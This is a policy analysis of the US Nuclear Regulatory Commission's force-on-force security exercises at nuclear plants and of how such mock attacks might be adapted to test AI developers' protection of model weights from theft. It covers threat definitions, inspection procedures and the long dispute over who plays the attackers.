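# Force-on-force exercises as a model for government tests of AI developers' security

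## Testing security by mock attack: the basic ideas

A force-on-force exercise is a live mock attack on a protected site. People with simulated weapons try to reach something valuable or dangerous, and the site's own guards try to stop them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian nuclear facilities, has run such exercises regularly at commercial power plants since 1991, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it tested each plant about once every eight years. Under the programme it had rebuilt by late 2004, it tests each plant every three years. The method might also be used to test companies that develop advanced AI, which hold trained models that criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. A government that wants to know whether those companies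 could stop a determined thief has much the same problem as a nuclear regulator.

### Plans and performance

The company that holds a plant's NRC licence, the licensee, must write and follow four NRC-approved plans under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. The plans cover physical security, guard training, the response to an attack, and computer security. The regulation also requires specific measures such as bullet-resisting walls for the control room and locks on unoccupied areas that hold vital equipment.

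A plant can meet every one of these requirements and still fail to stop an attack, because the parts of its defence must all work together and in time. The licensee must be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise a threat, and the defence fails if any of these steps fails. If, for example, each step worked nine times in ten and failures were independent, all four would work in about 66 per cent of attacks (0.9⁴). Timing can also defeat a defence that works as planned. If the alarm sounded on time and the guards reached their assigned positions in the planned five minutes, but the attackers needed only four to reach the equipment, an inspector who compared the site with its plan would find nothing wrong.

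Real exercises do reveal failures of this general kind. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the agency ran 33 exercises in 2025 and judged two ineffective because the sites, which both had approved plans, did not show they could carry out their protective strategies.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, King (2026) conceded that the agency's existing inspections mainly verify compliance with discrete requirements. Computer security has much the same problem. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, warned in its study of AI model security that an organisation can follow a flexible security framework and remain insecure, while a rigid framework can draw attention away from the organisation's particular needs and towards a fixed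 list.

In a performance test, the tester specifies an attacker and a goal, lets the attacker try, and judges the defence by whether the attacker reaches the goal. The result covers only what the attacker tried. King's paper argues for two exercises per inspection partly because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. Inspections and performance tests therefore complement each other, and the nuclear rules call for both. A licensee must keep its plans and also demonstrate on request that its people can carry out the duties the plans assign them.

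The balance between the two may soon shift, because in June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its prescriptive security requirements with a performance-based framework. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticized the proposal as a way for owners to save money by weakening protection. Whatever the motive, security would depend more on the quality of the test if there were fewer prescriptive requirements.

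### Four ways of checking security

People use "security test" for several activities that answer different questions.

A compliance inspection checks whether an organisation does what the rules require. A nuclear plant, for example, must keep a record of everyone to whom it has issued keys, passwords and similar devices, and must account for those devices at least once a year. An inspector can read the record and count the keys. Most of the NRC's security oversight is of this kind. Such inspections are useful because a missing key is a real weakness, but they do not show what an intruder with that key could reach.

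Vulnerability scans and penetration tests are used to find weaknesses in an organisation's systems. In a scan, software compares the organisation's machines with a catalogue of known flaws. It might report, for example, a server running an outdated version of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. In a penetration test, a person then tries to exploit such a flaw, usually within an agreed set of systems, to see whether it gives a way in. The result is a list of weaknesses to repair, but an organisation can repair them all and still not know whether its staff would notice a patient intruder who came by another route.

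In a red team exercise, an authorised group attacks an organisation as a real adversary would. The group pursues a goal, chooses its own path and usually tries to avoid notice, so the exercise tests how well the defenders detect and respond to an attack, as well as testing their software. A red team at an AI company might try to copy a trained model, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. RAND recommends roughly this kind of exercise from the middle of its scale of defences upwards, with an elite external team, substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and attention to what an insider could do. At the next level up, it adds attempts to exfiltrate the model, which means removing it from the area where the company protects it.

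A force-on-force exercise is similar to a red team exercise, but it is physical and a regulator runs it. At a nuclear power plant, a mock adversary force tries to reach enough safety equipment, and simulate destroying it, to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) design the scenarios around the site's suspected weak points. One set of guards defends against the mock attack while another continues to protect the plant. The important difference from most commercial red teaming is that the regulator, not the company being tested, decides what kind of attacker the defence must beat.

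"Red-teaming" has another meaning in AI. Red-teaming a model usually means testing its behaviour by trying to provoke bad outputs, such as instructions for a weapon. The red teams discussed here attack the buildings, networks and people around the model. The two kinds of red-teaming overlap slightly, because a cleverly written prompt can sometimes make the computer that runs a model execute an attacker's code. RAND therefore includes prompt attacks among the possible routes to theft, but only those that lead to code execution.

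### What a nuclear plant must be able to defeat

Whether a plant passes depends heavily on who attacks it. The NRC specifies this in the design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. Its regulations have included such descriptions since 1979, and the NRC revises them as the threat changes.

The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes an assault by well-trained people with military skills who are willing to kill or be killed and know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment that matters. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. They also have inside help, which may be passive (information only) or active (opening a door, disabling an alarm, joining the fight). The other threats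 on the list are vehicle bombs, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

The public text omits the number of attackers, which matters a great deal. In the 1990s the threat consisted of three attackers and a single passive insider, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. After 2001 the NRC adopted a tougher version. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to revise its threats and to consider, among other things, several coordinated teams with many members, suicide attacks, and help from several employees at once, but it did not require the NRC to adopt them all. Licensees must defend against threats "up to and including" the design basis threat and no further, so the NRC's choice affects what they spend, and a plant could pass every exercise and still be helpless against a larger force.

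Security at power reactors must prevent radiological sabotage, which the NRC's *Radiological sabotage* defines as any deliberate act against a plant or transport that could endanger public health and safety through exposure to radiation. The licensee must provide "high assurance" against unreasonable risk to the public and design its protection to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel.

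Reactors have back-ups, so attackers cannot succeed by breaking just anything. The rules therefore use the idea of a target set, which is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage, or would drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel. Suppose either of two pumps can keep a plant's core cool. The attackers would have to wreck both, so the two pumps together form a target set. If a worker could still save the core by opening a valve by hand, the attackers must also stop the worker, and that action belongs to the set. The licensee has to identify these combinations, consider cyber attacks when doing so, and take account of later changes to the equipment. The target sets turn the vague aim of damaging the plant into a list of things that the mock attackers must reach.

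A separate design basis threat covers theft and applies to two facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, that handle large enough quantities of highly enriched uranium or similar material. Its public text describes almost the same attackers as the sabotage version, except that they aim to steal material. This lesser-known part of the programme is the closer analogy to the theft of AI models.

### Section 170D

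Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005 and which appears in the U.S. Code as *Security evaluations*, requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at each facility in the classes that the NRC considers appropriate. The evaluations assess whether the facility's private guards can defend it against the applicable design basis threat, and they must include force-on-force exercises.

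The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the result. The agency must also make sure that licensees correct material defects in their guards' performance, and must send two committees of Congress a report every year, in classified and unclassified versions. It may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security when the threat is heightened.

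The law lets the NRC decide what is practicable and which measures against conflicts of interest are "necessary and appropriate". Congress did not specify who should play the attackers, how many exercises an evaluation needs, or what result counts as a pass. The NRC has decided these matters itself and has changed its decisions more than once. It now plans to stop conducting the exercises after the 2026–2028 cycle and to observe a single exercise run by each licensee instead.

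### Model weights and the people who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict how the stolen copy is used.

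Nobody can undo such a theft. The original stays in place, so nothing is visibly missing, and each copy can easily be copied again. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace, a stolen model keeps its capabilities. By 2024, according to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly; the reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. This gives regulators a strong reason to test early rather than wait to learn from real losses.

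RAND also supplied the vocabulary that most discussion of the subject now uses. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. The pairing is by number, so that SL3 describes a system likely to thwart attackers of class OC3. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

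| Attacker class | Who is attacking | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The scale runs from one person with a budget of $1,000 to about a thousand experts with up to $1 billion. The definition of the top level is cautious, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by attackers at the top of the scale. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 unattainable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements meant to give AI developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

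RAND defines each security level by which attackers the system would stop, but a company can implement only the measures that RAND lists for that level. The link between the measures and the outcome is expert judgement, and the experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some of those whom RAND interviewed thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautions that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could therefore adopt every SL3 measure without anyone knowing whether a criminal syndicate could still get the weights. The nuclear plant with the perfect plan has the same problem, and a mock attack is one of the few ways to get evidence of whether the measures work.

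Weights are convenient to test because a company can isolate them as a distinct digital object. The research ideas behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. But the nuclear method will need some changes, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, wherever the company has left it, while a saboteur at a reactor has to disable a whole combination of equipment.

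To run its exercises, the NRC has to decide who attacks, what the attackers may do, what counts as stopping them and how often to repeat the test. RAND's classes provide a preliminary description of the attacker but leave the other three decisions open. What would a government have to specify before it could use a mock attack to test whether an AI developer can protect its weights from theft?

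## How the NRC runs a force-on-force inspection

In 2025 and early 2026, two NRC inspection procedures governed mock attacks at power reactors. Under Inspection Procedure 71130.03, NRC inspectors designed an attack and judged how well the plant's guards dealt with it. Under Inspection Procedure 71130.05, they watched an exercise that the licensee designed and ran. The NRC (2025) cannot publicly share security-related information in parts of both procedures, but its staff have described how an inspection proceeds in some detail, most fully in a background paper that they sent to the commissioners with King's recommendations in February 2026.

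For an NRC-led inspection, the inspectors prepared in the office, then spent a week at the plant planning the attack. After two weeks away, they returned for a second week to watch it carried out. This took far more of their time than any other security inspection. King gives 393 hours as the usual figure, compared with 90 for an inspection under 71130.05.

### Planning week

The licensee knew the date in advance, partly because it had to staff two complete guard forces. The inspectors prepared using the site's security plans and procedures and the reports of earlier inspections.

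During the first week on site, which the NRC calls planning week, the licensee briefed the inspectors on its defences and the inspectors toured the plant. They noted how many guards would respond to an attack and which positions the guards would take. According to Leach's *NRC Overview of Security Training Programs at Nuclear Power Reactor Sites*, the inspectors also looked for targets and routes the attackers might use, and for anything that would make an exercise hard to control.

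NRC security and operations specialists then ran tabletop drills, in which people use a model of the site to talk through an attack. A specialist might place the attackers at a particular stretch of fence and ask who would respond, from where and how soon. The participants also discussed what local, state and federal police would do. Because such drills are easy to repeat, the inspectors could try a series of attacks and save the most revealing for the live exercise. But tabletop drills can't test whether guards would actually arrive when planned.

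The inspectors then chose the target set and wrote the scenarios with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, these military advisers also gave the mock attackers technical advice, helped to evaluate the site's guards and systems, and evaluated the attackers' performance. The NRC needs this last evaluation because a weak attack can make any plant look well defended. It calls the evaluation independent, although the advisers had also advised the attackers.

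At the end of the week, the inspectors gave the scenarios to the mock adversary force, a trained team that the industry manages and the NRC oversees. The team turned each scenario into a "mission narrative", a detailed plan of who would do what. The inspectors approved each narrative and passed it to the licensee.

### The gap between the visits

The licensee needed the narrative because it had to prepare much of the exercise. It drew up a matrix of events and controllers. Controllers follow an exercise, enforce its rules and decide the outcomes of simulated actions. The licensee also devised ways to simulate actions that nobody could carry out for real at a working plant, such as blowing open a door.

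This arrangement gave the attack plan to some of the licensee's own staff. An older NRC blog post, written when the attacks on each plant lasted three days and nights, described the target set as a secret known only to the attackers and the inspection team. Under the later procedure, surprise depended on the licensee's planners keeping the plan from the guards.

Meanwhile, the attackers rehearsed. The NRC supervised them from their selection and training through the exercise, and checked them against its performance standards.

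The licensee could also challenge a scenario during the gap. It could argue that part of the attack was unrealistic, that it went beyond the design basis threat, or that the description lacked detail. Industry representatives have also raised broader complaints. At a meeting with the NRC, they asked for exercises that involve more of the guards and test only the plant's response to an attack, leaving out programmes that other inspections cover. They also asked for a review of what the attackers' inside helper is assumed to know. This matters because attackers who know where every guard will stand are much harder to stop than attackers who have only seen the plant from the road.

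Settling such arguments before the exercise is sensible because nobody yet knows who would gain from a ruling. However, the company under test could negotiate for a weaker attack. The NRC limited that risk by keeping the power to approve scenarios. In response to outside feedback, it will lengthen the gap to three weeks from 2027.

### Exercise week

The plant's normal guards stayed on duty while the second guard force and the attackers carried weapons that fired blanks and a laser. The equipment, called the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES), recorded hits and misses. The NRC obtained it through an agreement with the Department of Energy, which had developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. NRC staff considered letting plants use their own laser equipment but decided against it because that equipment varied too much in safety and capability, and because the industry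 preferred the NRC's.

A thin partition blocks a laser but not a bullet, so a controller had to decide quickly whether the person behind it could keep fighting. Controllers also had to judge simulated explosions and keep everyone safe. According to Leach, the licensee had to be ready to control the exercise, and inspectors checked that it was. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC let plants replace some long briefings with computer-based ones, and the inspectors spent the time this saved watching the attackers and controllers prepare.

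After the exercise, the licensee critiqued its own performance. The inspectors assessed both the exercise and the critique, and checked that the licensee had entered every weakness in its system for tracking and correcting problems. The inspection team's leader then decided whether the result was reliable and, if so, whether the defence had worked.

If the exercise exposed a significant weakness, the licensee had to put compensatory measures in place, such as an extra guard, to cover the weakness until it could make a proper repair. According to the NRC's blog post, inspectors stayed on site until these measures were working. The agency then reviewed the longer-term repair.

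The NRC had the most influence before and after the attack, and the licensee had a good deal of practical control in between:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Target set and scenario | NRC inspectors, advised by the military |
| Detailed plan of attack | Mock attackers, subject to the inspectors' approval |
| Objections to the scenario | Licensee |
| Controller assignments and simulations | Licensee |
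| How to respond to the attack | The licensee's guards |
| What a simulated shot or explosion achieved | Controllers, with the laser equipment |
| First account of what went wrong | Licensee |
| Quality of the attackers' performance | Military advisers and NRC inspectors |
| Result of the exercise | Leader of the NRC team |

### An invented attack from start to finish

The attack described next is entirely invented. It takes place at the plant from the earlier example, whose target set is two cooling pumps and a valve that a worker can open by hand.

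During planning week, a tabletop drill suggests that the guards assigned to the first pump would have to cross an open yard. The inspectors choose this target set and write a scenario that takes advantage of the yard. One group of attackers will open fire at the main gate as a diversion. Another will break through the fence on the far side, using information from an insider about where the guards will go. The mock attackers turn the scenario into a timed plan, and the inspectors approve it.

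The licensee objects that no single employee could know every guard's position. The inspectors partly agree, so they let the attackers know only the positions that an ordinary worker could see on the way to work, and change nothing else in the scenario. The licensee then assigns controllers to the gate, the fence, the yard, both pump rooms and the valve. The licensee also decides that a marked box will represent an explosive charge, and that a controller will declare a door open 30 seconds after the attackers place the box against it.

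On the night of the exercise, the shooting starts at the gate. Ninety seconds later an alarm sounds at the far fence, where a controller has made the attackers wait as long as it would take to cut through. The operator in the alarm station sends guards to both pump rooms. In the yard, the lasers record hits on two attackers and a guard. A controller removes a second guard for hiding behind a plywood screen. Four minutes after the alarm, the attackers reach the first pump, place their box and wait for the controller to declare the pump destroyed. The guard who should have been there arrives a minute too late. The surviving attackers go on to the second pump, but guards already in position stop them there, and none of them gets near the valve.

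The core is safe, because one working pump is enough to cool it. But the guards lost a pump they meant to protect, and the attackers had part of the target set before anyone stopped them. In its critique, the licensee reports that the missing guard took a longer route to avoid the yard. The inspectors agree and add that the licensee overlooked a delay by the alarm operator, who took 40 seconds to recognise the shooting at the gate as a diversion. That night the licensee posts an extra guard beside the first pump, and the inspectors leave once that guard is in place. The licensee later builds a protected route across the yard and retrains its alarm operators.

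### Watching the licensee's own exercise

Licensees must also run their own exercises. Leach describes a requirement for at least one "fully integrated" exercise a year, involving guards, reactor operators and outside bodies such as the local police. Everyone in the security organisation must take part in a force-on-force exercise at least once a year and in a smaller drill every quarter. A drill might be a tabletop discussion, a timed run to assigned positions, or a limited fight against a few mock attackers.

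Under 71130.05, the inspectors reviewed the records of this programme and watched one of its exercises in each three-year cycle. They had much less control here than in the exercises the NRC led, where it relied on three safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios that its own inspectors had written. The background paper states that none of these applied when the NRC only observed.

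The inspectors therefore had to judge the test as well as the guards. The NRC's *Performance Evaluation Program*, a public procedure for new and restarting plants, covers the same kind of licensee programme and gives a good idea of what they looked for. It allows the licensee to recruit attackers from its own staff, another licensee or a local police tactical unit if they can closely imitate the design basis threat. If an exercise reveals little about the defence, inspectors look for the cause, such as attackers who had too little training or neglected some of their tactics, controllers who were slow to make decisions, or too many time-outs called by the licensee. Inspectors also check that the plant used no more guards than its security plans provide for, since it could otherwise pass by bringing in extra people for the day.

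The licensee's critique matters more here than in an NRC-led exercise. If inspectors notice a weakness the licensee has not recorded, they raise it and assess it formally, because a licensee will not correct weaknesses it misses.

A clear advantage of exercises run by licensees is that there are more of them. Each scenario must use a different target set or combination of target sets and vary the attackers' equipment and tactics, so that over time the scenarios challenge every part of the defence. One or two NRC attacks every three years cannot cover as much. But a plant's own staff may find it hard to imagine an attack they have not prepared for, and an inspector who only watches cannot order a different attack.

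### From three exercises to one

The NRC has twice cut the number of exercises it leads in each inspection. In 2014 it went from three to two and, to compensate, began observing a licensee's exercise. In 2018 the commissioners asked for a plan with only one NRC-led exercise, which they approved in May 2024. The NRC (2025) completely rewrote 71130.03 to fit the plan and strengthened the observation under 71130.05. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, at the start of the current three-year cycle.

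Each plant thus went from two NRC-led exercises and an observed one to a single NRC-led exercise and a more thorough observation. If the NRC-led exercise is cancelled, the inspectors must now come back, whereas before they could still learn something from the other one. The NRC planned 36 exercises in 2025 and cancelled three, two because of the weather and one because Congress had let the agency's funding lapse.

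King used a similar argument in February 2026 to recommend a return to two NRC-led exercises. Both would take place during one inspection, while the attackers, advisers and laser equipment were already on site, and the NRC would stop observing a separate exercise. Some in the industry called this a step backwards that would increase oversight. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners kept one NRC-led exercise and one observed exercise.

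They did accept King's proposal to give licensees a larger part in writing the scenarios. A licensee that chooses this option receives the target sets, the routes of attack and the attackers' characteristics from the NRC. It then writes the scenario, the mission narrative and the controller matrix, and the NRC reviews and approves them. King expected most if not all reactor operators to choose this option. He estimated that inspectors spend 32 hours approving a licensee's scenarios, compared with 96 hours developing their own. King acknowledged that the quality of scenarios could vary between plants, and that the NRC's oversight might look less direct.

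In June the NRC (2026) issued a new procedure, 71130.17, for force-on-force inspections. On 1 July this procedure replaced the two older ones in the NRC's *Security* (2026), which lists the inspections that every reactor site must undergo. The NRC plans to lead its last exercises under the new procedure in 2028.

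## Who plays the attackers at nuclear plants

NRC inspectors can choose the target and approve the plan, but other people carry out the attack. Since 2004 those people have come from the nuclear industry. Most are plant guards temporarily assigned to a force managed by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Critics objected as soon as NEI announced who would run the force. The NRC has reviewed the arrangement twice, in 2008 and 2019, and kept it both times.

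### Independence and capability

A mock adversary force should be independent, with no stake in whether the plant passes. It should also be capable, with skill that matches that of the attacker in the design basis threat. An outside team isn't necessarily skilled, and a skilled team may not try to win if it has a stake in the result.

The attack force that two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, set up in 2018 was capable but not independent. NRC staff concluded in *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (2019) that the force met or exceeded their performance standards, but its members worked for the companies whose plants they attacked. In 2003 the NRC itself gained nothing when a plant passed, but it had no attackers of its own. It would have had to recruit 40 people with special operations or security training to field a team, according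 to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), a special inquiry by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. State police officers do not work for the plant and have some of the needed skills, such as storming a house, but they are not trained to know which pumps keep a reactor cool.

A force can also be too skilled. When the NRC was considering a permanent team in 2003, industry executives worried that it would become so good at attacking plants that it would exceed the design basis threat. Their worry was self-interested but reasonable, because a team that attacks dozens of plants will learn things that few terrorists could.

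### From local guards to a composite force

Between 1991 and 2001, the industry assembled a new attacking team for each exercise. The team might include guards from other plants, police officers, and guards from the plant being tested. Guards who attacked their own workplace knew it well, but they had reason to want their colleagues to win and were trained in defence.

The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then ran pilot exercises at 14 plants. Its staff noticed that the attackers did not always use offensive tactics as well as a credible, well-trained force would. The attackers' performance also varied from one exercise to the next. The NRC blamed this on the mixture of sources the attackers came from in its August 2008 fact sheet, *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Uneven attackers are a problem even if they are good on average, because a regulator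 can't tell whether a plant did better than another because of its security or because it faced a weaker team.

In December 2003 the staff gave the commissioners five options:

- keep the existing system
- write standards that each licensee would use to train its own team
- write standards for a single pool of attackers that the industry would select and train
- use NRC employees or contractors
- use staff from elsewhere in the federal government.

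The staff recommended the industry pool, and the commissioners agreed. One reason was that the commissioners wanted the new force in place by October 2004. The staff also liked that guards would spend two or three years as attackers and then return to their plants to teach what they had learned. The chairman thought the industry should be responsible for the force and wanted federal attackers only as a last resort. But the commissioners told the staff to be ready to create an NRC force if the industry's proved inadequate.

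In June 2003 the Department of Energy (DOE), which guards nuclear weapons sites, had offered in writing to supply both attackers and controllers, but the paper left this option out. The staff member who developed the options told investigators he had informed the commissioners orally that DOE could do the job under an existing contract. The chairman and two commissioners did not remember hearing about the proposal. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the offer viable and thought the paper should have included it.

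The NRC then published standards for what it called the Composite Adversary Force. They covered physical fitness, firearms, communications, planning and team tactics, and emphasised attack over defence. According to the manual, these standards were not requirements. NEI had to find someone to build the force, and in June 2004, after considering two bids, it gave the Wackenhut Corporation a three-year contract that allowed eight weeks to recruit, train and mobilise a team.

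### The Wackenhut dispute

Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear power plants, so at those plants it would now employ both the attackers and the defenders.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman. It counted Wackenhut guards at 30 of 64 plants and argued that nobody would trust the results there, whatever oversight the NRC provided. It also objected to a Danish-owned company learning the defensive strategies and weak points of so many plants.

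Members of Congress protested too, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised the arrangement at a House hearing on 14 September 2004. In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, Wells (2004) faulted the NRC for delegating the task to an organisation that represents licensees. He said the choice of Wackenhut "raises questions about the force's independence", as quoted in a union press release on SecurityInfoWatch, *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*. He also doubted that the NRC's approach gave confidence that the force would be highly trained or would try hard to find weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service (2004) included the criticism in its briefing for members that month.

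The critics had a recent example. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the DOE Office of Inspector General, describes DOE's 26 June 2003 test of the guards at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores enriched uranium and dismantles weapons. Shortly before the test, someone let two of the guards see computer simulations of all four attacks. According to POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, the information included which building and wall the attackers would go for, what their target was, and whether they would use a diversion. The inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable". In its letter to the NRC, POGO identified the cheats as Wackenhut personnel.

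The NRC did not cancel the contract. In its reply to POGO, it said the commissioners had told their staff to make sure that Wackenhut kept the attackers clearly separate from its plant guards. In another reply, NRC staff said the commissioners had considered the conflict before allowing the industry to use its own employees. But the commissioners voted in December 2003, six months before NEI chose Wackenhut, so they can't have weighed this conflict. The head of the NRC's security office told investigators that the award had surprised him. The official who developed the options had expected NEI to manage the force itself, with guards on loan from across the industry.

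Four days before the House hearing, NEI made three commitments to the NRC. The manager of the attackers would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of the division that guarded nuclear plants. The force would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that Wackenhut's competitors guarded. No member would take part in an exercise at his or her home plant.

Anyone could check the last two commitments against the team's roster, and by 2006 about a third of the attackers came from other firms. The new reporting line was harder to verify. An NRC manager visited Wackenhut's headquarters, looked at the organisation chart and met the chief executive, but NEI's director of security admitted he had to take the chief executive's word for it. The separation was also incomplete, because both managers now reported to the chief executive.

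In 2006, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found these steps reasonable but thought they could not guarantee that the two parts of Wackenhut would not share information about exercises. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. In March 2006, the manager whose job was to keep the attackers separate from the guards took an operations position elsewhere in Wackenhut.

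By then Congress had required the NRC by law to mitigate conflicts of interest. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described the attackers in the exercises required by the new law as a force "from outside the plant", which was accurate but did not specify who paid them. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* repeated the same complaint after the GAO published a fuller report in March 2006. That report, *Nuclear Power Plants*, did not repeat the GAO's earlier criticism of Wackenhut in its assessment of the exercises. It noted that the attackers now had training in military tactics and used many of the capabilities in the design basis threat, as the GAO had recommended in 2003. The attackers had clearly become more capable, but the dispute over their independence was unresolved.

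### Would industry attackers go easy?

The argument against using attackers supplied by the industry assumes that the supplier gains when the plant passes and that others can't easily see how hard the attackers are trying. If both are true, we should expect these attackers to try less hard than real ones would.

The premise about incentives is strong. A guard company whose plants do badly may lose business. Entergy had ended Wackenhut's contract at the Indian Point plant in New York after an internal investigation of security there, according to POGO. NRC staff reasoned the same way in 2019 when they considered the force run by Entergy and NextEra. The companies had first proposed that each draw its attackers from its own sites, but the staff objected that a successful attack would directly harm the attackers' employer.

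But Wackenhut also had incentives to attack well. NEI could end its contract on ten days' notice if the attackers fell below the standards. Wackenhut also stood to gain if a plant guarded by a competitor failed, and an NRC manager worried at the time that it might attack those plants more aggressively. This would be unfair to the competitor but a better test. Wackenhut argued that any guard company with the contract would have faced the same accusation, since one firm or another guards every plant. This is true, but it is an argument against using guard companies. NEI has a conflict of interest too, because its members own the plants and would all rather pass, and even an individual attacker expects to return to a job at a plant.

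The NRC's defence was mostly aimed at the other premise, about whether anyone can observe effort. It had two main replies.

One of the NRC's replies was that its inspectors, not the attackers, design the exercise, so the attackers can't deliberately pick a hopeless route. This removes the easiest way to lose on purpose, but it does less to stop attackers from deliberately carrying out the plan badly. An attacker who waits three seconds behind a wall may be sensibly cautious or may be giving a guard time to arrive, and no scenario settles that in advance. The reply is also weaker now that licensees may write scenarios for the NRC to approve.

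The other reply was that experts watched the attackers closely. Military advisers graded the team, and NRC contractors followed it throughout each exercise. Inspectors also knew how long each guard should take to reach each position, so they might suspect a leak if a guard arrived too early. These are good safeguards, particularly the advisers, who have no commercial tie to the plants and know what a serious assault looks like. They would probably catch a team that gave up or ignored an open door. Small reductions in effort would be harder to catch, and an NRC manager conceded that it was impossible to observe everything.

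So both premises hold, though the second is weaker than the critics suggested. The evidence on whether the attackers held back mostly supports the NRC. The Inspector General's investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of irregularities. In one inspection that the GAO observed, at least some of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards should have been credited with stopping them first. Attackers who wanted the plant to look good would be unlikely to get that far.

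For its *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009), the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed NRC staff at headquarters, who ran the exercises, and in the regional offices, which supplied inspectors to help. Most of the regional staff they interviewed thought the inspections were too adversarial, and blamed an overly aggressive mentality among headquarters staff and the mock attackers. A few also thought the scenarios exaggerated the real threat. The headquarters staff who gave an opinion considered the exercises fair and the scenarios credible.

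This is the opposite of what the critics had predicted, but it is based only on impressions, and the two groups of inspectors had different backgrounds. All the headquarters inspectors had served in the military or the police, and most had been running these exercises for less than two years. The regional inspectors generally had more experience of ordinary inspections, which are less confrontational, and some may have disliked a level of aggression that the exercise needed. The auditors did not compare the attackers' performance at plants guarded by Wackenhut with their performance elsewhere, which would have tested the accusation more directly.

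Even that comparison might have shown little, because plants rarely fail. Suppose that honest attackers win 6 per cent of the time, about the share of exercises that the NRC judged ineffective in 2025. They would have about a 16 per cent chance (0.94³⁰) of losing all of 30 exercises, one at each plant that POGO counted as guarded by Wackenhut. A perfect record for the guards would look suspicious but could easily be luck. Detecting a modest loss of effort by the attackers would take many years of results, so the NRC has to rely on watching them and on rules about who may join them.

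Telling the guards what is coming can make an exercise worthless even when the attackers try their hardest. In the Y-12 case, the guards knew too much in advance, and no one suggested that the attackers had held back. A company that employs both the attackers and the guards has more opportunities to leak a plan, and military advisers who grade the attackers' tactics may not notice the leak.

### The Joint force and the decision of 2019

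Wackenhut's role passed to G4S, which was formed when Wackenhut's Danish owner merged with a British firm. The 2014 edition of the NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections* names G4S as the manager of the Composite Adversary Force and notes that it still guarded some plants. By then the commissioners had confirmed that NEI handled pay, scheduling and other administration, while the NRC controlled what the attackers did in an inspection.

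Another weakness was that companies could lose access to NEI's attackers if they left the group. Entergy and NextEra left in February 2018 and could not agree with NEI on terms to keep using them. The NRC still had to test the two companies' plants, so it let them create the Joint Composite Adversary Force, with attackers from both.

This force lacked some of the safeguards that had followed the Wackenhut dispute. For example, the original proposal did not separate its management from that of the plants' guards. The NRC compensated by supervising the force more closely, which meant taking staff from other work, and billed the companies an extra $455,296 for 2018. After seven exercises, NRC staff had seen no indication of an actual conflict of interest.

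The commissioners had asked for a long-term solution, and the staff compared three options. The staff had also approached DOE and the Department of Defense, but only the West Virginia National Guard, which has a battalion that specialises in protecting critical infrastructure, expressed interest.

| | Industry forces | Contractor hired by the NRC | West Virginia National Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
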